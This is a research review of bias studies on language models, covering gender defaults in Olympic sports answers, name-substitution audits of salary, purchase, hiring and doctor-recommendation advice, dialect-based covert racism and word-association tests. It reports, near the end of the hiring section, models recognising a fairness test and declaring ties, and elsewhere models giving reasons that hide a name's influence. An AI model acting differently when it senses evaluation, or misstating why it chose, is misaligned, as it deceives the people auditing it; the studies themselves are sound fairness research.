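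Models differed in how often they mentioned the gender. GPT-4o did so in 86% of its answers and Mistral Large in 78%, but the two Llama models did so in less than half. The Llamas had the lowest explicit bias scores, so they would have looked the fairest of the six models in a study that counted only answers that mentioned the gender. On answers that didn't, the larger Llama had the highest bias score.

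Biester suggests that tuning may discourage models from openly giving only men's results, while leaving the underlying assumption in place. She tested only tuned models, so her experiment can't show whether this is right.

Anyone who reads "Cristiano Ronaldo" in answer to the goals question knows that he is a man, but they can't see that the model has restricted the question to men's football, or that the answer would be different without this restriction.

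### Fencing, gymnastics and basketball

The average also varied widely between sports. Biester combined the explicit and implicit scores of all six models for the ten sports with the most events.

| Sport | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fencing | 0.43 |
| Swimming | 0.36 |
| Rowing | 0.28 |
| Athletics | 0.14 |
| Archery | 0.07 |
| Basketball | 0.05 |
| Handball | 0.03 |
| Field hockey | 0.02 |
| Indoor volleyball | −0.01 |
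| Artistic gymnastics | −0.32 |

In artistic gymnastics the models mostly gave the women's results. Only 10 of the 54 scores (18.5%) were positive, across nine Olympic Games and six models. Biester points out that survey respondents have classed gymnastics as a feminine sport and that American television has long given much of its gymnastics coverage to women. Famous athletes such as Simone Biles in gymnastics and Michael Phelps in swimming could matter too. If she is right, the models assume whichever event people talk about more, which is usually the men's. But she didn't measure how much text about each event the models were trained on, and she offers no specific explanation for fencing, where the lean towards men was strongest.

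A score near zero can hide a default assumption about gender when the same countries win medals in the men's and women's events. In 2016, the United States, Serbia and Spain won both the men's and women's basketball medals. The implicit score ignores the order of the medals, so an unlabelled answer about basketball that year scores exactly zero, whichever tournament it describes. This may partly explain basketball's low score.

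Football isn't among the ten because women's Olympic football began only in 1996, so the data contain just seven pairs of tournaments. The best experiment on this kind of default therefore gives no separate figure for football, despite the attention to Ronaldo and Sinclair.

### Naming a fictional athlete

Another way to test for a default gender is to mention a sport and see whether the model suggests a man's or a woman's name. Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, did this in Persian and English with GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's QwQ 32B. They asked the models to help a writer name a fictional character linked to one of ten sports, and ran each request 100 times. Persian suits this test because its pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she", so the wording doesn't reveal the character's gender. The researchers made similar requests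 about academic subjects, professions and colours.

All four models suggested almost no women's names in either language for football, basketball, wrestling and boxing. They suggested many more for gymnastics and figure skating. Kalhor and Bahrak found less gender balance in sports than in any of the other three areas.

They summarised the results with a skew index. For each sport, take the share of names that are female (p), double it, subtract one and ignore the sign. The index is the average over all N sports:

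skew = (|2p₁ − 1| + |2p₂ − 1| + … + |2p_N − 1|) ÷ N

Suppose a model always picks a man for football and a woman for gymnastics, and picks men and women equally often for tennis. The three sports score 1, 1 and 0, so the index is 0.67, even though half of all the names are female. A high index therefore means that the model ties sports closely to one gender or the other, not that it favours men overall.

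The paper is inconsistent about which language had the larger bias. Kalhor and Bahrak conclude that gender disparities were greater in Persian, but they also report that three of the four models, all except Gemini, had a higher skew index in English. The direction of the skew may explain some of this, because the index doesn't distinguish a lean towards women's names from a lean towards men's. For sports, they describe the English answers as more balanced, with more women's names for swimming and tennis, which women in Iran have less opportunity to take part in.

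Answering the goals question with Ronaldo is a factual error, but giving a fictional footballer a male name is not. Most professional footballers people read about are men, and a writer who wants a woman can ask for one. The near-total absence of women is still striking, since a model that drew names in proportion to the players would include some women. However, as with the lists of physicists, repeating a request adds little evidence if a model keeps giving the same few names.

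### Black and White footballers

No one appears to have published a controlled test of whether chatbots describe Black and White footballers differently in ordinary answers, match commentary or scouting reports.

Research on human writing can't establish what chatbots say about athletes. *Racial Biases in Social Media Discussions About Soccer Players* found that fans comment more on the physical attributes of Black players, but a chatbot learns from many kinds of text and is then tuned, so it could repeat, weaken or even reverse that pattern.

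The closest evidence about models comes from descriptions of invented people, not footballers. *Marked Personas* (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write descriptions of imaginary people and counted words from published lists of stereotypes. GPT-4 used more words from the list of stereotypes about Black people, such as "tall" and "athletic", when describing Black people than White people, while GPT-3.5 did the opposite. Both models are now old, and the method would need changes for football, where "athletic" is true of every professional. *What's in a Name?* (2024) found higher ratings for basketball players with names associated with Black Americans, but it collected numbers, not descriptions.

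A fair test would have to separate what a player does from how the model describes the player. *Investigating Sports Commentator Bias within a Large Corpus of American Football Broadcasts* (2019) explains why this is difficult with human commentators. Players' positions differ by race, and each position has its own vocabulary, so commentators can use different words for two racial groups without being biased. Commentary also mixes descriptions of a play, such as "a fast catch", with descriptions of the player, such as "he's just so fast". The researchers suggest comparing players in the same position with similar performances.

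Researchers could ask a chatbot to write two reports from the same match statistics, changing only the player's race. Names alone would not reliably indicate race in football, because a player called Williams or Silva could be Black or White. With the names of real stars, what the model learned about them in training could also affect the reports. The researchers could instead state the race of an invented player or attach a photograph. They could then count how often praise for speed and strength appeared in each report, and how often praise for intelligence and technique did.

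Commentary software is a harder case because it works from video, which shows players' skin colour. *SoccerNarrate* (2026) describes a system that generates live football commentary, and lists reproducing biases in the source material among its risks. The researchers mainly tested whether the commentary matched key events such as goals, and warn that it can name the wrong player, especially when the view is blocked or play moves quickly. They did not explicitly model the second commentator, who usually discusses tactics and players' qualities while the first describes the action. Descriptions of Black and White players would be most likely to differ in the second commentator's remarks.

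## Experiments that change only a person's name

To find out whether a chatbot gives different answers about people because of who they appear to be, researchers can send it the same request many times and change only the name of the person it concerns. If the average answers for Emily and Lakisha differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference, because nothing else changed. An experiment of this kind is a name-substitution audit. (The name belongs to someone the user asks about. The user's own name can also affect answers, which is a separate question.)

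### From job applications to chatbots

Researchers first used audits to study people. From the civil rights era onwards, they sent pairs of testers who looked and behaved alike but differed in race to apply for the same jobs or homes. In a well-known later version, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with White names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. (Here "a Black name" means one that Americans associate with Black people.) *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the absolute gap at 3.2 percentage points, which is small because few applicants of either group heard back.

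In a much larger experiment, published in 2022, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) report in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. The gap was 1.6 percentage points among applications for similar jobs at the same company.

Adapting the method to a chatbot takes four steps:

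1. Write a request with a blank for the name, such as "What salary should we offer ___?"
2. Choose names that most people associate with one gender and one racial group, usually from surveys.
3. Send the request with each name, repeating it if the model's answers vary.
4. Compare the averages for each group, and check that a few unusual names don't account for the difference.

These experiments measure the effect of a name, which is not quite the effect of race, because people also infer education, income and citizenship from names. A model that suggests a lower salary for Lakisha than for Emily may have learned an association with class as well as race. Lakisha gets the lower figure either way, but the distinction matters to anyone trying to explain or remove the gap.

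An audit also can't show whether a difference is justified. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of their race, from disparate impact, which is a policy that harms one group more than others without a sound reason. In *What's in a Name?*, Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School say that name audits are mainly relevant to disparate impact. They imagine a chatbot that gives more cautious investment advice to members of racial minorities, who have less money on average. Some people would defend this as prudent, and others would call it paternalistic.

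A name audit that finds no difference does not rule out bias. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, point out that software that deletes names before reading an application would pass every name audit, yet could still disadvantage a group through other details. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) supports this concern, citing a test of nine downloadable models in which the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' identities after researchers removed the identifying details.

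### Salaries, chess and a second-hand bicycle

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko wrote requests for advice in 14 situations. In each, the user wanted to buy a bicycle, car or house from someone, predict a chess match or one of three elections, rank a new athlete in one of four sports, or make a salary offer for one of three jobs. Each request had three versions, the shortest of which gave little more than the name. The next added a description, such as years of experience, and the longest also included a relevant number, such as the person's previous salary.

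That made 42 templates. The researchers paired each template with 40 names, ten for each combination of race (Black or White) and gender (male or female), and sent each resulting prompt 100 times, for 168,000 answers. Their main model was a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. They signalled race through names because GPT-4 often refused to answer if the request stated race. They repeated the work on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Google's PaLM 2, Llama 3 and Mistral Large. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the results don't describe current ones.

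The bicycle produced the most extreme result. With no information except the seller's name, GPT-4 suggested an opening offer of $226 on average to a White man and $61 to a Black woman. (The study counts a low offer as a disadvantage because it hurts the seller, though the user who asked for advice might be pleased with it.)

The salary offers differed less. The table shows the gaps in GPT-4's average offers, in dollars. A positive number means the offers were higher for White names or men's names.

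| Job | Information given | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard | Name only | 315 | 256 |
| | With experience | −424 | 251 |
| | With previous salary | −76 | −198 |
| Software developer | Name only | −1,340 | 1,035 |
| | With experience | −30 | 895 |
| | With previous salary | −20 | −76 |
| Lawyer | Name only | −527 | 3,638 |
| | With experience | 2,110 | 5,235 |
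| | With previous salary | −340 | −605 |

Men's names got higher offers for all three jobs unless the request included a previous salary. The largest gap, for lawyers with a stated amount of experience, was 8% of the average offer to a woman. The racial gaps had no consistent direction on GPT-4. They were clearer on the newer GPT-4o, where White names got $4,216 more for the lawyer's job and $3,221 more for the developer's when the request gave only a name.

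In chess, GPT-4 put every player's chance of winning at about 50% when the request gave only a name. When the request also described the player as exceptionally good at anticipating an opponent's moves, the average was 85% for men's names and 79% for women's. It was slightly higher for Black names (83%) than for White names (81%).

Salinas and colleagues conclude that most of their scenarios disadvantaged Black people and women, and Black women most of all. The finding about women holds across most of the requests. The racial finding is less consistent, and on GPT-4 it comes mainly from the purchases and, to a lesser degree, the elections. It also depends on only two surnames, Washington for every Black name and Becker for every White name. The researchers chose these because survey respondents reliably linked them to race, but an effect of the surnames themselves would look the same as an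 effect of race. The comparison between men and women avoids this problem because both had the same surnames.

### Basketball, hockey and lacrosse

The sports requests asked where a new professional would rank among the top 100 newcomers. Salinas and colleagues subtracted each rank from 101 and reported the result as a score, so a higher score is better. The table converts GPT-4's average scores back to ranks, so a lower number is better.

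| Sport | Name only: Black | Name only: White | With description: Black | With description: White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 46 | 48 | 16 | 22 |
| American football | 44 | 45 | 40 | 41 |
| Ice hockey | 46 | 45 | 20 | 22 |
| Lacrosse | 45 | 47 | 31 | 31 |

The researchers expected Black names to do better in basketball because many leading players are Black. Black names ranked two places higher, and six places higher when the request praised the player's skill and physical prowess. The researchers included lacrosse because it has few Black players, but White names did slightly worse there or the same. This suggests that the model wasn't simply following the racial make-up of each sport. That explanation fits GPT-4o's rankings even less well. Given only a name, GPT-4o ranked Black players two to five places higher in all four sports.

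The two models also showed opposite gender gaps. GPT-4 ranked men's names two or three places higher when it had only the name, while GPT-4o ranked women's names three or four places higher. The requests did not specify whether the competition was for men or women. Given a woman's name, a model may have ranked her in a women's tournament. The two ranks would then refer to different fields of players, and the gap between them would be weak evidence of bias.

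### Why a number helped and a description didn't

Adding a number to the prompt removed most of the differences between groups in every kind of request. When the user gave the bicycle's market value as $500, GPT-4's offers ranged from $393 to $396 across all four groups. When the user said in the sports requests that similar players had ranked between 40th and 50th, GPT-4 put every player 45th, the middle of that range.

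The likely reason is that the number nearly determines the answer, so the model can calculate it, or take a little off a known price, without guessing from the name. The clearest example is chess, where the longest request gave ratings of 1800 for the named player and 1600 for the opponent. The standard formula for such ratings gives the stronger player an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−200/400)), or 0.76, and GPT-4's average was 0.76 for every group.

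A description of the item for sale leaves room for assumptions based on the seller's name, and may even add to them. When the prompt gave no details about a house, GPT-4's offers to Black and White sellers were about the same. When the prompt said the house had three bedrooms and was in Austin, Texas, offers to White sellers were about $27,000 higher. Some answers included the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Adding an estimated price of $500,000 reduced the gap to $263.

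Including a number in the request didn't always reduce bias. In the city council election, GPT-4 gave Black and White candidates the same 43% chance of winning, but when the request said that the candidate had raised $300,000, the averages became 45% for Black names and 52% for White names. No formula converts campaign funds into a chance of winning, and the request didn't give the opponent's total, so the model still had to guess. However, the same kind of detail produced almost no gap in the elections for mayor and senator.

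If an earlier employer underpaid a woman, a chatbot that bases its offer on her old salary will repeat the underpayment. A name audit won't detect this because it gives every candidate the same previous salary.

### Résumés and salary advice

Most name audits keep the person's qualifications the same. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT invent the qualifications. They asked it for résumés in 54 occupations, using 16 women's names and 16 men's names, and then had it score each résumé from 1 to 100. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports almost 17,300 résumés for each gender, while Walsh, writing for the University of California, reports nearly 40,000 in total.

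In the résumés it wrote, ChatGPT made women 1.6 years younger than men on average and gave them less experience. American census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. The women's résumés then got lower scores, and older men's résumés got the highest.

ChatGPT had already given the women weaker records, so their lower scores don't show that it would rate a woman below a man with the same record. The experiment is better evidence of how an assumption can build up over several steps. For example, an applicant might ask a chatbot to draft a résumé from a few details, and an employer might use another chatbot to sort the applications. *Nature* accepted the paper in August 2025, so the version of ChatGPT it tested is much older than those of late 2026.

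Salary advice seems especially prone to this kind of bias. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and others that compared three tasks. The study found negligible bias in answers to benchmark questions (standard test questions with known answers) and the most bias in advice on negotiating pay. This fits the pattern in the Stanford audit, since nobody can look up the right salary to ask for. The bias could also directly harm a woman who follows the advice and asks for less.

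Keita and colleagues ran a salary test on 2,484 anonymous résumés. They turned each into twelve applications, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for every application, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate for men was 1.0 to 2.8% higher than for women in all ten combinations of model and role.

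Besides the name, these applications differed in title ("Mr." or "Mrs."), pronouns, and stereotyped wording, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". On a smaller set of 300 résumés, the researchers tested four models with the wording held constant. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as the senior expert. Where detectable, this effect made up between a third and three-fifths of the original gap. The masculine wording raised the estimate in every case. An applicant can change such wording more easily than a name, but an audit that varies only names would miss its effect.

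### Audits that favoured women and minorities

Several careful audits have found the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found in human employers. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, from granting parole to going on a date. "Yes" was always the good outcome for that person. They varied age, race and gender, either by stating them or by giving an age and a name, and recorded the model's probability of answering "yes".

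The score compares each group with a 60-year-old White man. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%. Claude favoured women, non-binary people and every non-White group when the request stated race and gender. With names alone, these preferences were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant. People over 60 did worse than younger people in both versions.

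Through a public records request, Gaebler and colleagues obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept those of the 801 applicants who had submitted both a résumé and a video interview, and made eight versions of each application, with names and pronouns to match each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then gave a hiring score from 1 to 5 based on the résumé and a transcript of the interview.

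The models generally gave women moderately higher scores than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher scores than White ones. Mistral's models showed smaller racial differences. To check whether the models might favour minority teachers because the district was racially diverse, the researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with a mostly White district in West Virginia. The pattern persisted, as it did when they gave GPT-3.5 only the résumé and when they told it to follow federal rules against discrimination.

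The original applications couldn't have isolated the effect of a name. The researchers first compared how often GPT-3.5 gave high scores to the real applicants in each group, which is close to what a New York City law requires of companies that use hiring software. Black and Hispanic applicants got high scores more often than White applicants if only a 5 counted as high, but less often if a 4 also counted. Even a clear gap might have reflected differences in qualifications rather than bias.

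### Recommending a doctor

In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) gave seven models sets of five invented family doctors and asked which one a patient should see. They randomized each doctor's name, patient rating, fee, experience and other details, so the results show how much a name matters compared with the other details. On average, each doctor had a 20% chance of being recommended.

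Before the main data collection, the researchers decided that a difference of up to 1.5 percentage points between groups would count as negligible. They used an equivalence test, which can show that there is no meaningful difference, but only if the whole range of uncertainty falls between −1.5 and +1.5 points. An ordinary test may find no significant difference simply because there is too little data.

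| Name | Effect on the chance of a recommendation (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, compared with man | +2.5 | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| South Asian, compared with White | +2.9 | 1.7 to 4.0 |
| Hispanic, compared with White | +2.8 | 1.7 to 3.9 |
| Black, compared with White | +1.3 | 0.3 to 2.4 |
| East Asian, compared with White | +0.3 | −0.8 to 1.3 |

The first three ranges lie entirely above the limit, so the models favoured those groups by more than the researchers had called negligible. The range for Black names crosses the limit, so that effect may or may not be negligible, while the range for East Asian names lies entirely within it. All these effects are small compared with that of raising a doctor's patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5, which added 31 points.

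The models also gave a short reason for each choice, and at most 0.03% of the reasons mentioned gender or ethnicity. A patient reading the reason would have no hint that the name had influenced the choice.

One of the study's own checks failed. Two names from the same group should have done equally well if the models were responding only to the group a name suggests, but they did not. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from particular names, perhaps familiar ones. The study also tested only modest models, GPT-4o-mini and six small downloadable ones.

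Gillani and Baig tested four newer Claude models on the same 50 sets of doctors. Women's names again did better, but this time East Asian names stood out. The models chose 31 to 36% of doctors with East Asian names, against 12 to 19% of those with White names. The agreement between the four models doesn't rule out chance, because if East Asian names happened to fall on doctors with good ratings in those sets, all four would show the same pattern. The researchers treat the trial as exploratory.

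### Newer models in hiring tests

The best evidence of change over time comes from Gao and colleagues, who gave the same test to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for applicants to real entry-level job advertisements. The test used 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in having a Black or a White name. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, said "yes" to only the White name in 953 pairs and to only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of all pairs, about the size of the overall gap that the experiment with 83,000 applications found among human employers.

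Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names over White names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models in the gender comparison favoured women. The largest gap in favour of women was 5.8 points, for Claude 3 Haiku from 2024. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender. Some other recent models did, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which favoured Black names by 1.0 point.

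A second audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), tested five newer and larger models, including Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. The models scored each person from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four people. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. One or two would probably look significant by chance, and after the researchers corrected for this, none did. In hiring, the result closest to a racial difference was a score 0.05 points higher for Black names.

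The researchers also checked that their method could detect bias. When they added an artificial gap of half a place to the rankings of emergency patients, the analysis measured a gap of 0.48. It couldn't reliably detect added gaps of a tenth of a place, so it could have missed very small biases. The main results are averages over five models, which could also hide a bias in one of them. For example, a one-point preference in Qwen3.5 alone would shift the average by only a fifth of a point.

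Both audits mostly tested models with reasoning switched off, whereas many chatbots in everyday use have it on. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two models, the small scoring advantage for Black names shrank further.

### Why the direction differs

A common explanation is that companies tuned their models to avoid discrimination and overcorrected. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suggest this in the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), and Gao and colleagues think it fits the reversal after 2023. Neither group compared a model before and after tuning, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

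The dates don't fit it perfectly either. The reversal that Gao and colleagues found depends on a single model from 2023, GPT-3.5. Claude 2.0, released the same year, favoured women and minorities in Tamkin and colleagues' test. GPT-3.5 favoured White men's names in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit but women and minorities in Gaebler and colleagues' audit. The two audits may have used different versions of the model, and they also gave it different tasks. Gao and colleagues asked for one word about a brief profile, while Gaebler and colleagues supplied a full application and had the model summarise it before giving a score.

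The kind of answer requested can affect bias as much as the choice of model. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study by Nghiem and others in which some groups did better when the model compared candidates for a job but worse when it set a salary for one person at a time. A hiring question calls for a judgement about who deserves the job, whereas a salary question may lead the model to predict what such a person usually earns. If women earn less on average, a model could favour them in hiring and still suggest paying them less. This would help explain why models have favoured men more often in salary tests than in tests of who gets an interview.

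Realistic detail can also bring out a bias. Keita and colleagues report that Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working when the researchers added realistic context to the hiring task. They also tried to remove the bias by steering the models' internal activity.

Models may also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a ranking of four identical applications under names from four racial groups, the models declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also always declared a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. But real candidates are never identical, so these ties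 are weak evidence of how a model would rank them. The researchers therefore gave the four candidates different qualifications, rotating the names so that each group had the strong and weak applications equally often. The models then identified the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time, and still showed no detectable racial preference.

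## Open and hidden stereotypes about human groups

A name is a fairly obvious cue to a person's gender or race, and some models could recognize a name audit as a fairness test. Other cues are harder to notice. A message in African American English can suggest that its writer is Black without mentioning race, and a list of words to sort into pairs doesn't look like a question about men and women. Bias is overt if it appears when a request names a group, and covert if it appears only in response to indirect cues like these. Psychologists usually use the terms "explicit" and "implicit". A chatbot with little overt bias can still have a lot of covert bias, probably because developers tune it mostly on examples that make the group obvious.

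### Finishing a sentence about a group

In the simplest test of overt bias, a model is given the beginning of a sentence about a group and completes it. In March 2024, UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, and IRCAI, a research centre under UNESCO's auspices, published results from such tests on Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT. IRCAI's *New Report Highlights Urgent Need for Addressing Gender Bias in AI Systems* (2024) lists sexist completions, negative portrayals of gay people and cultural stereotypes among the findings.

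According to nadja.co's *Generative AI shows clear gender and racial bias, UNESCO finds* (2024), Llama 2 completed "a gay person is" negatively 70% of the time, and GPT-2 did so 60% of the time. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, gave positive or neutral completions more than 80% of the time. In a separate word test, the models linked women's names with words such as "home" and "children", and men's names with "executive" and "salary", according to Tech & Learning's *UN Research Sheds Light On AI Bias*.

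Companies have since replaced all three models. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the models differ in size, age and training text. But a much larger comparison, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. It gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models produced text that clearly favoured the group called "we" and disparaged others, but only some of the tuned models did.

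In the UN News article *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, Carmo (2026) reported that about one in five completions of sentences beginning with a person's gender were sexist or misogynistic. The article does not name the models or give the year of the test, so the figure may not describe the chatbots of 2026.

### The same message in two dialects

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. For example, "she be working" means that she works regularly. Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes to dialects by playing people recordings in two dialects and asking what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this method to 12 language models. The newest was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the results describe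 older models.

The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They put each text into a phrase such as "a person who says ___ tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" was more probable after the original than after the translation, the dialect must have caused the difference, because the meaning was the same. They found similar results with unpaired tweets, which are more realistic because people who speak different dialects also tend to write about different topics.

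The adjectives came from a series of psychological studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. For three early models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three words were also among the five that people chose most often for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. People in those studies also chose some positive words, such as "musical" and "loyal", while the models' other adjectives included "dirty", "rude" and "aggressive". Overall, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in the studies.

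The same models gave much more favourable answers when the researchers named African Americans as a group. The top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, including "brilliant", whereas their top adjectives for speakers of the dialect were all negative.

Hofmann and colleagues found that a general association between non-standard English and ignorance could not adequately account for the results. They tested this with texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with texts containing random errors. Each of eight features of African American English, including "finna" for something about to happen and the omission of "is" or "are", also produced stereotypes on its own. Texts with more of these features produced stronger stereotypes.

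### Jobs and court verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues then had the models match the writers of the tweets to 84 occupations. The jobs with the weakest links to African American English, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly require a university degree. Those with the strongest links included cook, soldier and guard, as well as singer and comedian. Across the occupations with a prestige rating, the strength of the link accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige.

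In two further experiments, the models decided criminal cases in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder and offered a choice between life in prison and death, the models chose death for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used Standard American English.

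No court decides cases from a tweet, so these rates can't predict what would happen in a real trial. Given only a tweet, a model has to rely on whatever the text suggests about the defendant. In the Stanford name audit, most gaps between groups disappeared when the request included a number that nearly settled the answer, and strong evidence of guilt or innocence might have a similar effect. The job results are closer to current practice, since some employers already use software to analyse applicants' social media posts.

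### What human feedback changed

To see whether tuning helps, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were on average, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Cue | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The request names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| The request quotes African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

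The overt stereotypes became much more positive, while the small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract describes human feedback as exacerbating the discrepancy between the two. That is accurate, but the gap grew because the overt answers improved and not because the covert ones got worse. Each average comes from only nine prompts, so the test could also have missed a modest improvement in the covert stereotypes. OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training between the two models as well. (Trials that compare a model before and after preference tuning give cleaner evidence about its effects.)

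Larger models were better at processing African American English and showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones, but they showed more covert prejudice.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to what developers look for. Most people recognise overt racism, so developers try to remove it with data filters and human feedback. Few people notice prejudice against a dialect, and common sets of feedback examples include none that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training a model on such examples.

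### Word-association tests for chatbots

Psychologists often measure people's hidden bias with the Implicit Association Test. Participants sort words using two keys, and the test measures whether they are faster when, for example, women and family share a key than when women and careers do. Reaction times would mean little for a chatbot, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, had chatbots pair the words in writing. In a typical prompt, they listed words such as "wedding" and "office" and asked the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one.

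The score adds up how often the pairings fit the stereotype. For a test with words for school subjects, it is:

score = (share of humanities words paired with "girl") + (share of science words paired with "boy") − 1

In one answer, GPT-4 paired five of the seven humanities words with "girl" and five of the seven science words with "boy", so its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Scores range from −1, when every pairing goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every pairing fits it. A model that picks at random would average 0.

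Between March and May 2024, Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found bias on 19. The largest racial effects appeared when models paired "black" and "white" with good or bad qualities, with guilt or innocence, and with weapons or harmless objects. In one answer, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". The bias was smaller for African and Arab names and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. On sexual orientation, the models tended to favour gay people.

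GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on existing tests. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to say which of two people was at fault, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. None of the models ever refused the word-association task. When asked to check its own answers for bias, GPT-4 mostly failed to find any, so an output filter built on it would probably have let biased answers through.

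Later models have shown the same discrepancy. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they tended to pair negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender" (not transgender).

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that reasoning before answering reduced these scores for Claude and GPT but not for Gemini and Llama. The scores fell most for stereotypes linking Black people with guilt and women with family. They barely changed for skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people.

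The same researchers repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear near good or bad ones. "Restore", for instance, often appears near "peace" or "health", and "cause" near "damage". Reasoning didn't weaken these associations in any of the models. Its effect on stereotypes may therefore come from values that the models learned in tuning and can apply only when they reason. The comparison is less clear for GPT than for Claude because it used two separate models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rather than one model with reasoning switched on and off.

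### How tuning can increase covert bias

The dialect study compared two OpenAI models that may have differed in several ways. Llama 3 allows a closer comparison because Meta publishes both a base version and a tuned one. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions of the model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The two versions share their pretraining and differ only in post-training.

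The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in two closely matched forms. The covert form asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The overt form asked how strongly it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Other prompts used words for good and bad qualities, or for guilt and innocence. An unbiased model would reject nearly all the overt statements and, in the covert form, pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

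| Stereotyped answers | Base model | Tuned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Covert: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Tuning therefore nearly eliminated the overt bias and greatly increased the covert bias. Part of this change may have nothing to do with race. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, and if it sometimes misunderstands the task, its answers will be closer to chance. The base model's 49.6% on the overt questions could be mostly guesswork, and its 64.1% on the covert questions could understate an association that became clearer once the model had learned to do the task.

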